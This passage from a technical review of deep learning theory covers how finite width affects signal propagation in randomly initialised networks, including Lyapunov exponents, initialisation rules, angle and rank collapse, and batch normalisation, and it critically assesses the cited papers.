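| 1 | −1.27 | 4.93 | $10^{-55}$ |
| 2 | −0.577 | 1.64 | $10^{-25}$ |
| 10 | −0.103 | 0.221 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | −0.010 | 0.020 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 0.002 | 0.90 |

The mean squared length is 1 in every row. At width 10, only about 1.3% of networks have an output longer than their input after 100 layers. Half of the mean comes from the roughly one network in 180,000 whose output has a squared length above about 16,000. The average over 10,000 simulated networks would therefore probably be far below 1.

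In very narrow networks, the exponent depends strongly on the shape of the weight distribution. At width 1 it is the average of $\ln|w|$. For variance 1 this is $-0.635$ for Gaussian weights, $-0.451$ for uniform weights and zero for weights of $\pm1$. In the earlier example of width 2 with entries $\pm1/\sqrt2$, the product eventually becomes the zero matrix, so the exponent is minus infinity. These differences shrink as the layers get wider. Caesar shows that the kurtosis of the weights changes the drift of a linear network only at order $1/n^2$. *Asymptotic Lyapunov exponents for large random matrices* (2016) proves a limit for general entries of mean zero and variance one, with an explicit rate of convergence.

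Random biases stop the signal from vanishing, but a gap between its mean and typical values remains. At width 1 the signal obeys $h_l=w_lh_{l-1}+b_l$. With critical Gaussian weights, each layer adds the variance of the bias to the mean square, which therefore grows without limit. The signal's distribution still converges, because the Lyapunov exponent is negative. Kesten proved that the limiting distribution of such a recursion generally has a power-law tail, which here is heavy enough to make the variance infinite.

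### What a data set shows

Measuring the variance of a network's outputs over a data set gives the value for one draw of the weights, not the average over draws. In *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog (2026) measured this variance for 10,000 random ReLU networks of width 10, using all the training images of a standard photograph collection. With He and colleagues' entry variance, the measured variance was below 0.001 after 80 layers in at least 90% of the networks. Three of the four other random initialisations they tried gave the same result, but with the fourth, MetaInit, the variances exploded.

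They prove that the kurtosis of a single output grows to infinity with depth when the widths are bounded, and infer that the variance in any finite sample must go to zero. The conclusion is right for these networks, but the inference does not hold in general. For example, a number that is $\pm1$ except once in a million draws, when it is $\pm100$, has a kurtosis of about 99. Rarer and larger exceptions would raise the kurtosis without limit, but the variance in most samples would stay close to 1. The negative drift of the logarithm explains the shrinking signal more directly, because it describes most networks and not only the extreme ones.

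They also trained networks with widths and depths from 5 to 50, and found that those with a large output kurtosis at initialisation learned little in 500 steps. This does not separate the effect of the kurtosis from that of the drift, because both get worse as networks become deeper and narrower.

### Random-walk initialisation

If the logarithm drifts downward by about $1/N$ per layer, slightly larger weights can cancel the drift. Sussillo and Abbott proposed this in 2014. They write $N$ for the width and multiply all Gaussian weights of variance $1/N$ by a factor $g$, which adds $\ln g^2$ to each step of the log squared length. The walk has no drift if $\ln g^2 = 1/N$, so

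$$g=\exp\!\left(\frac1{2N}\right).$$

At width 100 this is 1.005. The approximation is good unless the layers are very narrow. At width 10 it leaves a drift of $-0.0033$ per layer, which reduces the typical squared length to 0.72 of its initial value after 100 layers. At width 1 the remaining drift is $-0.27$ per layer.

Their simulation sent random vectors backward through 500 linear layers of width 100 with $g=1.005$. As they had predicted, the average logarithm stayed near zero and the variance grew linearly with depth. However, their equation for this variance gives $1/(2N)$ per layer for the logarithm of the squared length, but the correct value is about $2/N$, as in the log-normal law. Their value is right for the logarithm of the length, which is half as large and so has a quarter of the variance. After 500 layers of width 100, the standard deviation is about 1.6 for the log length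 and 3.2 for the log squared length. The match in their simulation suggests that they plotted the log length.

For ReLU their series expansion has a drift of $-2/N$ on top of the usual halving, where the correct leading term is $-5/(2N)$. They noticed that the series fitted poorly and replaced it with a formula fitted to numerical results:

$$g_{\text{ReLU}}=\sqrt2\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1.2}{\max(N,6)-2.4}\right).$$

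For wide layers this amounts to a drift of $-2.4/N$, which is close to the correct value.

They then trained networks of about four million weights each to classify handwritten digits. Because the number of weights was fixed, deeper networks were narrower, with 1,228 units per layer at depth 4 and 88 at depth 512. For ReLU, the lowest training errors occurred with $g$ between 1.4 and 1.55. This result does not test the correction for finite width, since the uncorrected value of 1.414 and the corrected value of 1.434 at width 88 both lie in this range.

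The experiments show that very deep plain networks can train. The best networks with 1,000 layers of width 249 made only about 50 mistakes on the training digits. But extra depth did not lower the training error on any of the tasks, and for classifying digits the best network had depth 2.

### Lyapunov initialisation for leaky ReLU

Leaky ReLU is a variant of ReLU with slope $\alpha$ for negative inputs. Kogler and colleagues proved that in leaky ReLU networks $\frac1L\ln\|h_L\|$ converges to a Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, which is the same for every nonzero input. They also proved a central limit theorem, which implies that $\ln\|h_L\|$ is approximately normal with mean $\lambda L$ and a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt L$. For Gaussian weights, both results follow from the ordinary limit theorems, so the new theorems matter most for other weight distributions, such as uniform ones.

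The analysis assumes that the weight matrices have independent entries whose density is bounded, has a finite second moment and is positive near zero. The last condition excludes weights drawn uniformly from $[0,a]$. With such weights, a signal with only positive coordinates stays positive, so the activation's negative slope $\alpha$ never applies. A signal with only negative coordinates stays negative and is multiplied by $\alpha$ at every layer, so it has a different growth rate.

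The theorem also fails for ordinary ReLU networks, because their signal can become exactly zero. At width 10, this happens within 100 layers in about 9% of networks.

For Gaussian entries with standard deviation $\sigma$, the exponent is $\lambda=\ln\sigma+I(n,\alpha)$, where

$$I(n,\alpha)=\int_0^\infty\frac{1}{2t}\left[e^{-t}-\left(\frac{(1+2t)^{-1/2}+(1+2\alpha^2t)^{-1/2}}{2}\right)^{n}\right]dt .$$

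The proof uses a formula for the logarithm as an integral of exponentials. The exponential of a sum over $n$ independent units is a product, so its average is the $n$-th power of the average for one unit. Setting $\alpha=1$ makes the network linear and gives $\frac12[\psi(n/2)+\ln2]$, which agrees with the digamma formula.

Lyapunov initialisation sets $\sigma=e^{-I(n,\alpha)}$, which makes the Lyapunov exponent exactly zero. With width 10 and slope 0.1, He initialisation gives $\sigma=0.445$ and an exponent of $-0.145$, so a typical signal shrinks to about one two-millionth of its length over 100 layers. Lyapunov initialisation gives $\sigma=0.514$. In a linear network, it sets $n\sigma^2=\frac n2e^{-\psi(n/2)}$, which is 1.109 at width 10 and 1.010 at width 100.

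The fluctuations of order $\sqrt L$ remain, so Kogler and colleagues suggest drawing a number of networks proportional to $\sqrt L$ and keeping the one whose average output length is closest to 1. In a linear network of width 10 and depth 100 with zero exponent, the length for a given input ends within a factor of two of its starting value in about 23% of draws, so ten draws contain such a network about 93% of the time. In linear and leaky ReLU networks without biases, it takes less computation to draw one network and multiply every weight matrix by a suitable constant, which can give any desired average output length. Kogler and colleagues' experiments do not include this alternative.

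In their main test, they trained leaky ReLU networks of width 10 and depth 100 on handwritten digits, with 100 random starts for each rule. Some networks failed to train, but those that succeeded usually scored above 85%, and many more succeeded with the new rules. Sampling helped in the first few passes through the data but not later.

In a second test, networks with 60 layers of width 2 were trained to fit the polynomial $x^5+x^2-x$. After 10,000 steps, the median training loss was 3.18 with He and colleagues' rule, practically the same as for a network that always outputs zero. It was 0.63 with Lyapunov initialisation alone and 0.22 with Lyapunov initialisation and sampling.

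These medians cover only the best 80 of 100 starts, because some of the Lyapunov networks began with enormous losses. Leaving out the worst starts hides some of the harm a zero exponent can do. The average test losses show a smaller gap, 1.20 for He and colleagues' rule against 0.83 and 0.22. The 1.20 is also hard to reconcile with a median training loss of 3.18, since a median that high implies an average of at least 1.59. The benefit seems real at these widths, but its size is uncertain, and few people would choose such narrow networks for these tasks.

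### The finite-width edge of chaos

With a smooth nonlinear function such as tanh, the length of a signal tends to settle at a fixed value, so the distance between the signals from two nearby inputs is more informative. The edge of chaos is the set of weight and bias variances at which this distance neither grows nor shrinks with depth. In a linear network the distance behaves like the length of a single signal, since $Px-Pz=P(x-z)$.

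The infinite-width theory gives a factor $\chi_1$ by which each layer multiplies a small squared distance, and the edge lies at $\chi_1=1$. At width $N$, Caesar finds that the log squared distance has drift and variance per layer of

$$\ln\chi_1+\frac{a_1}{N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{b_1}{N}.$$

A linear network has $a_1=-1$ and $b_1=2$. For tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, $a_1=-1.68$ and $b_1=3.99$. Since $a_1$ is negative, $\chi_1$ must exceed 1 to keep the typical distance constant. For tanh, this raises the weight variance at the edge, measured in units of $1/N$, by about $7.9/N$. At width 64, it rises from 1.76 to 1.88.

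To test the formulas, Caesar simulated the signals without drawing any weight matrices. Given the signals in one layer, those in the next are exactly Gaussian, so they can be drawn directly with the right variances and covariance. At widths 64 and 256, the measured drift was within 2% of the formula for a wide range of signal sizes. The shift of the edge was 13% larger than predicted at width 64 and matched the prediction within the statistical error from width 256 upward. At width 16, the formula for the drift fails for small signals because the signal size then takes too many layers to settle.

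The shift also removes most of the gradient's decay in the width-64 tanh networks mentioned earlier. For a gradient with a random direction at the output, the table shows the squared length 96 layers below, relative to the squared length at the output.

| Weight variance (units of $1/N$) | Median | Mean | Middle half of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76 (infinite-width edge) | 0.08 | 1.6 | 0.015 to 0.43 |
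| 1.88 (finite-width edge) | 0.83 | – | – |

In a tanh network at the infinite-width edge, the typical gradient shrinks while the mean grows. A log-normal variable whose logarithm has mean $\mu L$ and variance $vL$ has mean $\exp(\mu L+\tfrac12vL)$, so the mean gradient grows at the rate $(a_1+\tfrac12b_1)/N$ per layer. In a linear network, the two terms cancel exactly. In a tanh network, an unusually large or small signal persists for several layers and shifts their factors in the same direction. This adds to the variance of the sum more than it lowers the drift, and $a_1+\tfrac12b_1$ is about $+0.32$. Keeping the mean constant therefore requires smaller weights, but the typical value stays constant only with larger ones.

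Caesar uses this to settle a disagreement. Simulations had put the edge at a larger weight variance in narrow networks, while calculations had found no shift at order $1/N$. The simulations followed single networks, so they measured the typical value. The calculations were of averages, and they used an expansion in the ratio of depth to width. In that expansion, a small shift of the edge looks like an ordinary correction until the depth is comparable to the width. The explanation is convincing, although the figure of 0.32 is only an estimate. In direct simulations at widths 64 and above, the growth rate of the mean, multiplied by $N$, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.8 along the edge.

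### Preserving the mean or the typical value

For a linear network of width 10 and depth 100, the two choices give these squared output lengths, relative to the input:

| Preserved quantity | $n\sigma^2$ | Mean | Typical value | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.00000001 to 0.07 |
| Typical value | 1.109 | 31,000 | 1 | 0.0004 to 2,200 |

Preserving the typical value makes the mean grow approximately as $e^{L/n}$. People train one network at a time, so the typical value is the better guide to what they will see, and a huge mean does no harm if it comes from draws that almost never occur. But a larger entry variance moves the whole distribution upward without narrowing it, so in both rows the ends of the 90% range still differ by a factor of about five million. One intermediate choice is to keep the average length constant, instead of the average squared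 length, which takes about half the correction.

The log squared length falls by about $L/n$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2L/n}$. This drift exceeds the standard deviation only if the network is more than twice as deep as it is wide. The standard deviation is then at least 2, so a squared length seven times too large or too small is not unusual. Correcting the drift therefore makes little difference in shallower networks, where the spread is larger than the drift, and still leaves a large spread in deeper ones. Increasing the width reduces both the drift and the spread.

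Caesar's training runs fit this picture. They used networks of width 64 on handwritten digits, with 100 networks for each rule and depth.

| Function and rule | Accuracy, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, mean-preserving | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, typical-preserving | 94.5% | 74.4% |
| tanh, infinite-width edge of chaos | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| tanh, finite-width edge of chaos | 95.2% | 90.3% |
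| ReLU, mean-preserving | 91.0% | 49.1% |
| ReLU, typical-preserving | 92.0% | 48.0% |

The first two rows use no biases at the start, and the two edge-of-chaos rows also adjust the first layer and the size of the signal. Within each pair of rows, the finite-width correction clearly changed accuracy only for ReLU at 32 layers. At 96 layers, the differences are within the statistical error. For tanh, most of the improvement came from the other adjustments.

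A correction fitted to each network separately would not remove the spread either. Caesar followed 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 tanh networks with 200 layers of width 64. About 40% of the variance in the log squared distance was common to all the pairs in a network, and rescaling that network's weights could offset it. The other 60% differed between pairs in the same network, so no single scale factor could correct it.

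## Two inputs through the same network

The average Gram matrix of a critically scaled network is the identity. How close a single network comes to that average depends on both the squared lengths on the diagonal of its Gram matrix and the off-diagonal entries, which show to what extent perpendicular inputs stay perpendicular.

### An exact recursion

Let $x$ and $z$ be perpendicular inputs of length 1, and let $G$ be the 2 by 2 Gram matrix of their signals after some number of layers. Its diagonal entries $G_{11}$ and $G_{22}$ are the squared lengths of the two signals, and $G_{12}$ is their inner product. The weights are Gaussian with $n_l\sigma_l^2=1$, so the average of $G$ is the identity at every depth.

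Suppose the next layer has $n$ units, and call the two new signals at unit $i$ $a_i$ and $b_i$. For a given $G$, these are Gaussian numbers with variances $G_{11}/n$ and $G_{22}/n$ and covariance $G_{12}/n$, and different units are independent. The new inner product is $G_{12}'=\sum_i a_ib_i$. When one squares this sum and averages, the $n(n-1)$ terms with two different units each contribute $G_{12}^2/n^2$. By Wick's theorem, the $n$ terms with a repeated unit each contribute $(G_{11}G_{22}+2G_{12}^2)/n^2$. So

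$$E[G_{12}'^2]=\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)G_{12}^2+\frac1n\,G_{11}G_{22},\qquad E[G_{11}'G_{22}']=G_{11}G_{22}+\frac2n\,G_{12}^2,$$

where the second equation follows in the same way. Even if the incoming signals are exactly perpendicular, the layer gives them an inner product with variance $G_{11}G_{22}/n$.

Two combinations of these quantities evolve separately. The average of $G_{11}G_{22}+2G_{12}^2$ grows by a factor of $1+2/n$ per layer, and the average of $G_{11}G_{22}-G_{12}^2$ shrinks by a factor of $1-1/n$. The second combination is the determinant of $G$, which is the squared area of the parallelogram spanned by the two signals. Both start at 1, so with

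$$A=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\Big(1+\frac2{n_l}\Big),\qquad D=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\Big(1-\frac1{n_l}\Big),$$

the averages after $L$ layers are

$$E[G_{12}^2]=\frac{A-D}{3},\qquad E[G_{11}G_{22}]=\frac{A+2D}{3}.$$

At width 100 and depth 10, $A=1.219$ and $D=0.904$. The average of $G_{12}^2$ is 0.105, so $G_{12}$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.32. At depth 100, $A=7.24$ and $D=0.37$, and the standard deviation is 1.51, which is larger than the average squared length of either output.

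The second formula also shows that the two squared lengths become correlated. Their correlation is zero after one layer and 0.27 after a hundred layers of width 100, and it approaches 1/3 as depth grows. A network that makes one output unusually long therefore tends to make others long too.

If the cosine between the inputs is $c$ instead of 0, the average of $G_{12}^2$ is $\big[(1+2c^2)A-(1-c^2)D\big]/3$. For two inputs at 60 degrees and ten layers of width 100, the inner product has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.37.

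### A theorem for fixed depth

Hacohen and Weinshall proved a bound that does not require Gaussian weights. Their Theorem 12 uses their own choice of entry variances and assumes that no hidden width exceeds the smallest, $m$, by more than a fixed amount. Under these conditions, every entry of the Gram matrix has variance $O(1/m)$, meaning at most a constant divided by $m$ once $m$ is large. The same bound holds for products taken from the output side.

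Unlike Theorem 10, this theorem requires the weights to have bounded kurtosis, but its proof still does not use their bounded range. As printed, the range condition limits each weight to a constant times $\sigma_l^2$. Wide layers cannot meet this condition, because their $\sigma_l$ is small and their weights have typical size $\sigma_l$, which is then far larger than $\sigma_l^2$. The limit was presumably meant to apply to the squared weight.

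The proof tracks three averages by induction on the number of layers. For one layer with $n$ units and entry variance $1/n$, the average square of an off-diagonal entry is $1/n$, and the average square of a diagonal entry is $1+(\kappa-1)/n$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis. The average product of two different diagonal entries is 1.

For the induction step, let $W$ be the first matrix and $B$ the Gram matrix of all the layers after it, so that $G_{ij}=\sum_{\nu,\rho}W_{\nu i}B_{\nu\rho}W_{\rho j}$. For $i\ne j$, squaring and averaging leaves only the terms in which each weight appears twice:

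$$E[G_{ij}^2]=\frac1{n^2}\Big(\sum_{\nu\neq\rho}E[B_{\nu\rho}^2]+\sum_{\nu}E[B_{\nu\nu}^2]\Big).$$

The first sum has about $n^2$ terms of order $1/n$, and the second has $n$ terms close to 1. Dividing by $n^2$ makes both sums of order $1/n$. The diagonal entries require a similar count, in which the bounded kurtosis controls the terms where all four factors are the same weight.

This equation also shows how depth enters. The first sum passes the existing off-diagonal variance on almost unchanged, and the second adds about $1/n$ for the new layer. The constant in $O(1/m)$ is therefore about equal to the number of layers at first, and later it grows exponentially. The exact formula gives these values for Gaussian weights at width 100:

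| Depth | Standard deviation of $G_{12}$ | Variance times width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 229 |
| 1,000 | about 11,500 | $1.3\times10^{10}$ |

The last column does not stay bounded as depth increases, so no single constant works for all depths, and the theorem covers only networks of a fixed depth whose width grows. To keep the standard deviation near 0.1, a ten-layer network needs a width of about 1,000, and a hundred-layer network needs about 10,000.

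Hacohen and Weinshall deduce convergence in probability from the bound on the variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random variable differs from its mean by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most its variance divided by $\varepsilon^2$. The probability of a deviation larger than any fixed $\varepsilon$ therefore goes to zero as $m$ grows, and each entry of the Gram matrix approaches the corresponding entry of the identity. For ten Gaussian layers of width 10,000, the inequality bounds the probability that $|G_{12}|$ exceeds 0.1 by 10%. $G_{12}$ is nearly normal in this case, so the true probability is about 0.2%.

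For the complete network, the limit is zero instead, because the output is small under their entry variances. This result is correct but does not show the relative fluctuations. With ten outputs, the last layer contributes factors of 1.2 to $A$ and 0.9 to $D$ however wide the hidden layers are. The inner product of the outputs for two perpendicular inputs then has a standard deviation of at least 32% of the average squared output length.

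Even if each entry converges, the matrix as a whole is not necessarily close to the identity. In a single layer with 784 inputs and 1,000 units, each off-diagonal entry has a standard deviation of only 0.03, but each column contains 783 of them, and their squares add up to about 0.78.

### The collapse of angles

Large inner products can come from long outputs or from small angles between them. Let $\theta$ be the angle between two signals $u$ and $v$ that enter a layer $W$ of width $n$. Rescaling a signal leaves the angle unchanged, so we can assume both have length 1. We can then write $v=\cos\theta\,u+\sin\theta\,w$, where $w$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $u$. The vectors $Wu$ and $Ww$ are independent and Gaussian.

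Let $q$ be the part of $Ww$ perpendicular to $Wu$. The parallelogram spanned by $Wu$ and $Wv$ has squared area $\sin^2\theta\,\|Wu\|^2\|q\|^2$. Dividing this by the two squared lengths gives the squared sine of the new angle $\theta'$:

$$\sin^2\theta'=\sin^2\theta\;\frac{\|q\|^2}{\|Wv\|^2}.$$

Here $n\|Wv\|^2$ is a chi-squared variable with $n$ degrees of freedom. The vector $q$ has lost one direction, so $n\|q\|^2$ has $n-1$. Taking the average logarithm gives the exact change per layer,

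$$E[\ln\sin^2\theta']-\ln\sin^2\theta=\psi\Big(\frac{n-1}2\Big)-\psi\Big(\frac n2\Big)\approx-\frac1n-\frac{3}{2n^2},$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function. The change does not depend on the current angle. At width 2 it is exactly $-\ln4$, so the typical sine halves at every layer.

At width 100, the typical sine for two perpendicular inputs corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees after 10 layers, 37 degrees after 100 and 0.4 degrees after 1,000. These are angles between the lines through the two outputs, because the outputs can also point in opposite directions. Once the depth far exceeds the width, all outputs lie close to a single line.

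The entry variance does not appear in the formula because changing it scales the lengths of both signals by the same factor. No choice of variance therefore slows the collapse, and the corrections that keep the typical length constant in narrow networks do not affect it either.

The collapse rate is twice the gap between the product's first two Lyapunov exponents, which describe the growth of its two largest singular values. *Lyapunov exponents for products of complex Gaussian random matrices* (2012) credits Newman with the exact digamma formula for these exponents when the matrix entries are real Gaussians.

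While the typical sine falls, the average angle stays constant. The proof adds one unit with Gaussian weights on top of the new layer. If the layer's outputs for $u$ and $v$ are at angle $\theta'$, this unit gives them opposite signs with probability $\theta'/\pi$. The extra unit and the new layer together also act on $u$ and $v$ as a single unit with Gaussian weights, up to an overall scale, so the overall probability of opposite signs is $\theta/\pi$. Therefore $E[\theta']=\theta$. Since each angle ends near 0 or 180 degrees, two inputs that start 60 degrees apart end up pointing in nearly opposite directions in a third of networks and in nearly the same direction in the rest.

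Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, describe this process in the limit where depth and width grow in proportion. With time $t$ equal to the layer number divided by the width, the angle in a linear network obeys

$$d\theta=\sin\theta\;dB_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The random step at each layer has a standard deviation of about $\sin\theta/\sqrt n$, or 5.7 degrees for perpendicular signals at width 100. The steps shrink as the signals align, so an angle that has wandered close to 0 or 180 degrees seldom gets away. For nearly aligned signals, the log squared sine has a variance of about $4/n$ per layer. Its fall exceeds its standard deviation only when the depth is more than about four times the width, so some pairs in moderately deep networks stay well apart.

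Li and colleagues also determined how close to linear a ReLU-like function must be for this equation to apply. Suppose its slopes for positive and negative inputs are $1+c_+/n^p$ and $1+c_-/n^p$, where $c_+$ and $c_-$ are different constants. If $p>1/2$, the angles follow the linear equation. If $p=1/2$, the equation gains a term that reduces the angle between the signals. If $p<1/2$, the angle drops to zero within a vanishing fraction of the depth. At width 10,000, the slopes must therefore differ by much less than 0.01 for angles to change as they do in a linear network.

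### ReLU networks collapse faster

Ordinary ReLU networks pull signals together even at infinite width. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, calculated the effect of finite width with Gaussian weights. For small angles, measured in radians,

$$\ln\sin^2\theta'\approx\ln\sin^2\theta-\frac{2}{3\pi}\,\theta-\frac2n,$$

with a variance of about $8/n$ around this value. The finite-width drift and the variance are both twice those of a linear network. The reason is that two nearly aligned signals switch on almost the same half of the units, so the layer acts on them like a linear layer of width $n/2$.

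Without the term $2/n$, the angle declines slowly, following the infinite-width formula of about $3\pi/l$ after $l$ layers, but the term eventually makes the decline exponential. The two terms are equal when the angle is $3\pi/n$, which the infinite-width formula reaches at a depth about equal to the width. In simulations of 5,000 networks of width 256, with inputs starting 0.1 radians apart, a statistical test could not distinguish the predicted and simulated distributions of angles after 30 layers.

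They then trained 45 network shapes, ten times each, on three image datasets for one pass through the data. Networks with smaller predicted angles tended to have lower test accuracy. Deep and narrow networks also have strongly fluctuating gradients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the angle.

### From angles to rank

When every pair of outputs aligns, the matrix whose columns are the outputs approaches rank one, which is called rank collapse. The network then passes on only a single number about each input, as if one of its hidden layers had a single unit.

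*Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2020) uses the theory of random matrix products to study a product of layers, each the identity plus a multiple of a Gaussian matrix. As layers are added, the ratio of the product's second singular value to its first tends to zero. The paper's lemma states this as convergence to a rank-one matrix once the product is divided by its largest singular value. Strictly, the normalised product does not converge to a fixed matrix, because each new layer changes the common output direction.

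Rank collapse affects training even when the signals keep a reasonable length. The gradient for the weights of one output unit is the last hidden signal times a number that depends on the error. If all the hidden signals lie on one line, so do these gradients, and every input can only move the weights along that line.

Daneshmand and colleagues measured the numerical rank and accuracy of ReLU networks of width 128 on pictures of clothing. The rank fell with depth, and plain networks with more than ten layers learned almost nothing in 75 passes through the data. But these networks used PyTorch's default initialisation, which gives the weights one sixth of the critical variance for ReLU. The signals therefore vanished as well as the rank collapsing, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

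### How batch normalisation preserves rank

Batch normalisation is a standard operation on a group of inputs, called a batch. In its simplified form, it divides each unit's signals by their root mean square over the batch. This can change the angles between signal vectors because it rescales each unit by a different factor, whereas dividing a whole vector by one number would leave the angles unchanged.

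Let $H$ be the matrix of hidden signals, with $d$ units as rows and $N$ inputs as columns, and let $M=HH^T/N$. Batch normalisation makes every diagonal entry of $M$ equal to 1, so its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ always sum to $d$. The rank of $H$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{rank}(H)\;\geq\;\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{d^2}{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2}.$$

Small off-diagonal entries of $M$ thus guarantee a high rank. With weights symmetric about zero, these entries average to zero over very many layers. Daneshmand and colleagues turned this observation into a lower bound of order $\sqrt d$ on the rank, averaged over an infinite number of layers. The bound also holds for a soft rank, which counts only the singular values $s$ with $s^2/N$ above a threshold $\tau$:

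$$\text{average soft rank}\;\geq\;(1-\tau)^2\sqrt{(1-\alpha)\,d}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ depends on the long-run distribution of the signals. The theorem applies to linear networks that add only a small random update to the signal before each normalisation. It also assumes bounded weights, inputs of full rank and a unique long-run distribution. The $\sqrt d$ rate requires $\alpha$ to stay below some fixed number less than 1 as the width grows. Daneshmand and colleagues proved only that $\alpha$ is below 1, but in their measurements it was below 0.9 for widths above 10 and fell as the width increased.

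The bound is a weak numerical guarantee. For width 100, $\tau=1/2$ and $\alpha=0.9$, it is 0.79, less than one singular value. Even with $\alpha=0$, it would be only 2.5.

A corollary extends the bound from the average over layers to every layer. For the exact rank this adds little, since a product of square Gaussian matrices also has full rank at any finite depth with probability one. For the soft rank, the corollary assumes that the soft rank never increases with depth. In one of the paper's experiments, batch normalisation amplified small differences between nearly parallel inputs within a few layers, which contradicts this assumption.

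The simulations are more convincing than the bound. Over a million layers, the average soft rank grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$ for widths $d$ from 8 to 256, including in networks without the small-update restriction. At width 32, the numerical rank stayed above $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$ with batch normalisation and fell rapidly without it.

Two interventions test whether rank matters for training. In the first, researchers adjusted the weights of plain networks, without using labels, to raise the rank of the hidden signals. Very deep networks prepared this way trained faster than batch-normalised ones.

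The second intervention kept batch normalisation but drew the weights uniformly from $[0,2/\sqrt d]$ instead of $[-1/\sqrt d,1/\sqrt d]$. This leaves the variance unchanged but raises the mean from 0 to $1/\sqrt d$. The earlier formula for weights with nonzero mean implies that a layer of width 128 multiplies the average squared signal by about 128 in the equal-entries direction and by 1/3 in the directions perpendicular to it. The rank fell sharply, and even large image networks could no longer fit their training data. The two results are better evidence than the correlation with depth, although both interventions change more than the rank.

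### Nearly perpendicular signals

Batch normalisation can reduce the correlation between inputs as well as preserve rank. *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks* (Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach, 2021) follows two inputs through linear networks of width 32. Perpendicular inputs became aligned in plain networks, while highly correlated inputs became nearly perpendicular in networks with batch normalisation.

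They measured the distance between the Gram matrix of a batch of $N$ signals, scaled to trace 1, and $I/N$. On average, after $l+1$ layers this distance is at most

$$2\Big(1-\frac23a\Big)^l+\frac{3N}{a\sqrt d},$$

if the smallest singular value of $H$, scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1, is at least $a$ in every layer. The first term vanishes exponentially with depth, and the second shrinks as the width grows.

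The distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when the second term is below 1. Since $a$ is at most $1/\sqrt N$, the width must exceed $9N^3$, which is 9,000 for a batch of ten. The bound far understates the effect. In simulations, the distance fell for about 20 layers and then levelled off at a value nearly proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, as the theory predicts.

A specially built initialisation can also make the hidden signals perpendicular without batch normalisation. In ReLU networks of width 800, it removed most of the training slowdown that otherwise came with depth. This supports the view that alignment at the start is one cause of slow training, and that batch normalisation helps partly by undoing that alignment.

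### Later work on rank collapse

Transformers have an additional source of collapse, because their attention layers replace each signal in a sequence with a weighted average of all of them. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proved that a single random attention layer pushes its output towards rank one as the sequence gets longer. With perpendicular inputs, the largest singular value of the matrix of averaging weights tends to 1, while the second shrinks like one over the square root of the sequence length. Repeated multiplication across layers makes the collapse worse. Subtracting the uniform average from the attention matrix removes the collapse within a layer.

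In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) studied feedforward blocks, the other main component of transformers. Plain stacks of these blocks lose rank with depth, but connections that carry the signal around each block preserve some of it. With these connections, the rank still collapses if the network normalises the signal after adding each block's output, but it levels off if the network normalises only the input to each block. The rank of the derivative matrix at initialisation predicted which networks could learn to classify small photographs.

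In the synthetic experiments of *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), 29% of runs with default initialisation had signals that were effectively rank one. The collapse was already present after a single gradient step, which suggests that the initial weights caused it. The paper's conclusion is more cautious than that of the earlier work, because moderately low rank did not harm some networks.

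The depth-to-width ratio also matters for trained networks. During training, the hidden signals of inputs from the same class tend to cluster, more tightly in later layers. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, found that in wide linear networks the total tightening depends on depth and width only through $L/n$. The rate of tightening also depends on the data, unlike the rate of angle collapse at initialisation.

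## The singular values of the whole product

In a wide, critically scaled network of fixed depth, every entry of the Gram matrix is close to the matching entry of the identity. But the Gram matrix's eigenvalues, which are the network's squared singular values, range from almost zero to several times their average. Averaging the Gram matrix over networks removes this spread, because each network stretches different directions.

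A small example shows how. Take a Gram matrix with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, whose first principal direction makes a uniformly random angle $\theta$ with the first axis:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1+0.9\cos2\theta & 0.9\sin2\theta\\ 0.9\sin2\theta & 1-0.9\cos2\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sine and cosine average to zero, so the average of $G$ is the identity. But every draw multiplies the squared length by 1.9 in one direction and by 0.1 in the perpendicular direction, so none is close to an isometry.

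### Adding up the off-diagonal entries

In a wide network the spread comes from the sheer number of entries. Let $G$ be the Gram matrix of $L$ square Gaussian layers of width $n$, with eigenvalues $x_1,\ldots,x_n$. For a symmetric matrix, the squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. Applied to $G-I$, this gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-1)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i}(G_{ii}-1)^2+\frac1n\sum_{i\neq j}G_{ij}^2 .$$

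Each row has $n-1$ off-diagonal entries, and the recursion for two inputs gave each of them a variance of about $L/n$. Together they contribute about $L$ to the variance of the eigenvalues, while the diagonal contributes only about $2L/n$. The factor of $n$ cancels in the off-diagonal sum, so the eigenvalues have a variance of about $L$ however wide the layers are.

At width 100, this approximation works for ten layers but fails for a hundred. Under the exact recursion, the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1 is 10.6 for ten layers, close to $L$, but 233 for a hundred layers, more than twice $L$.

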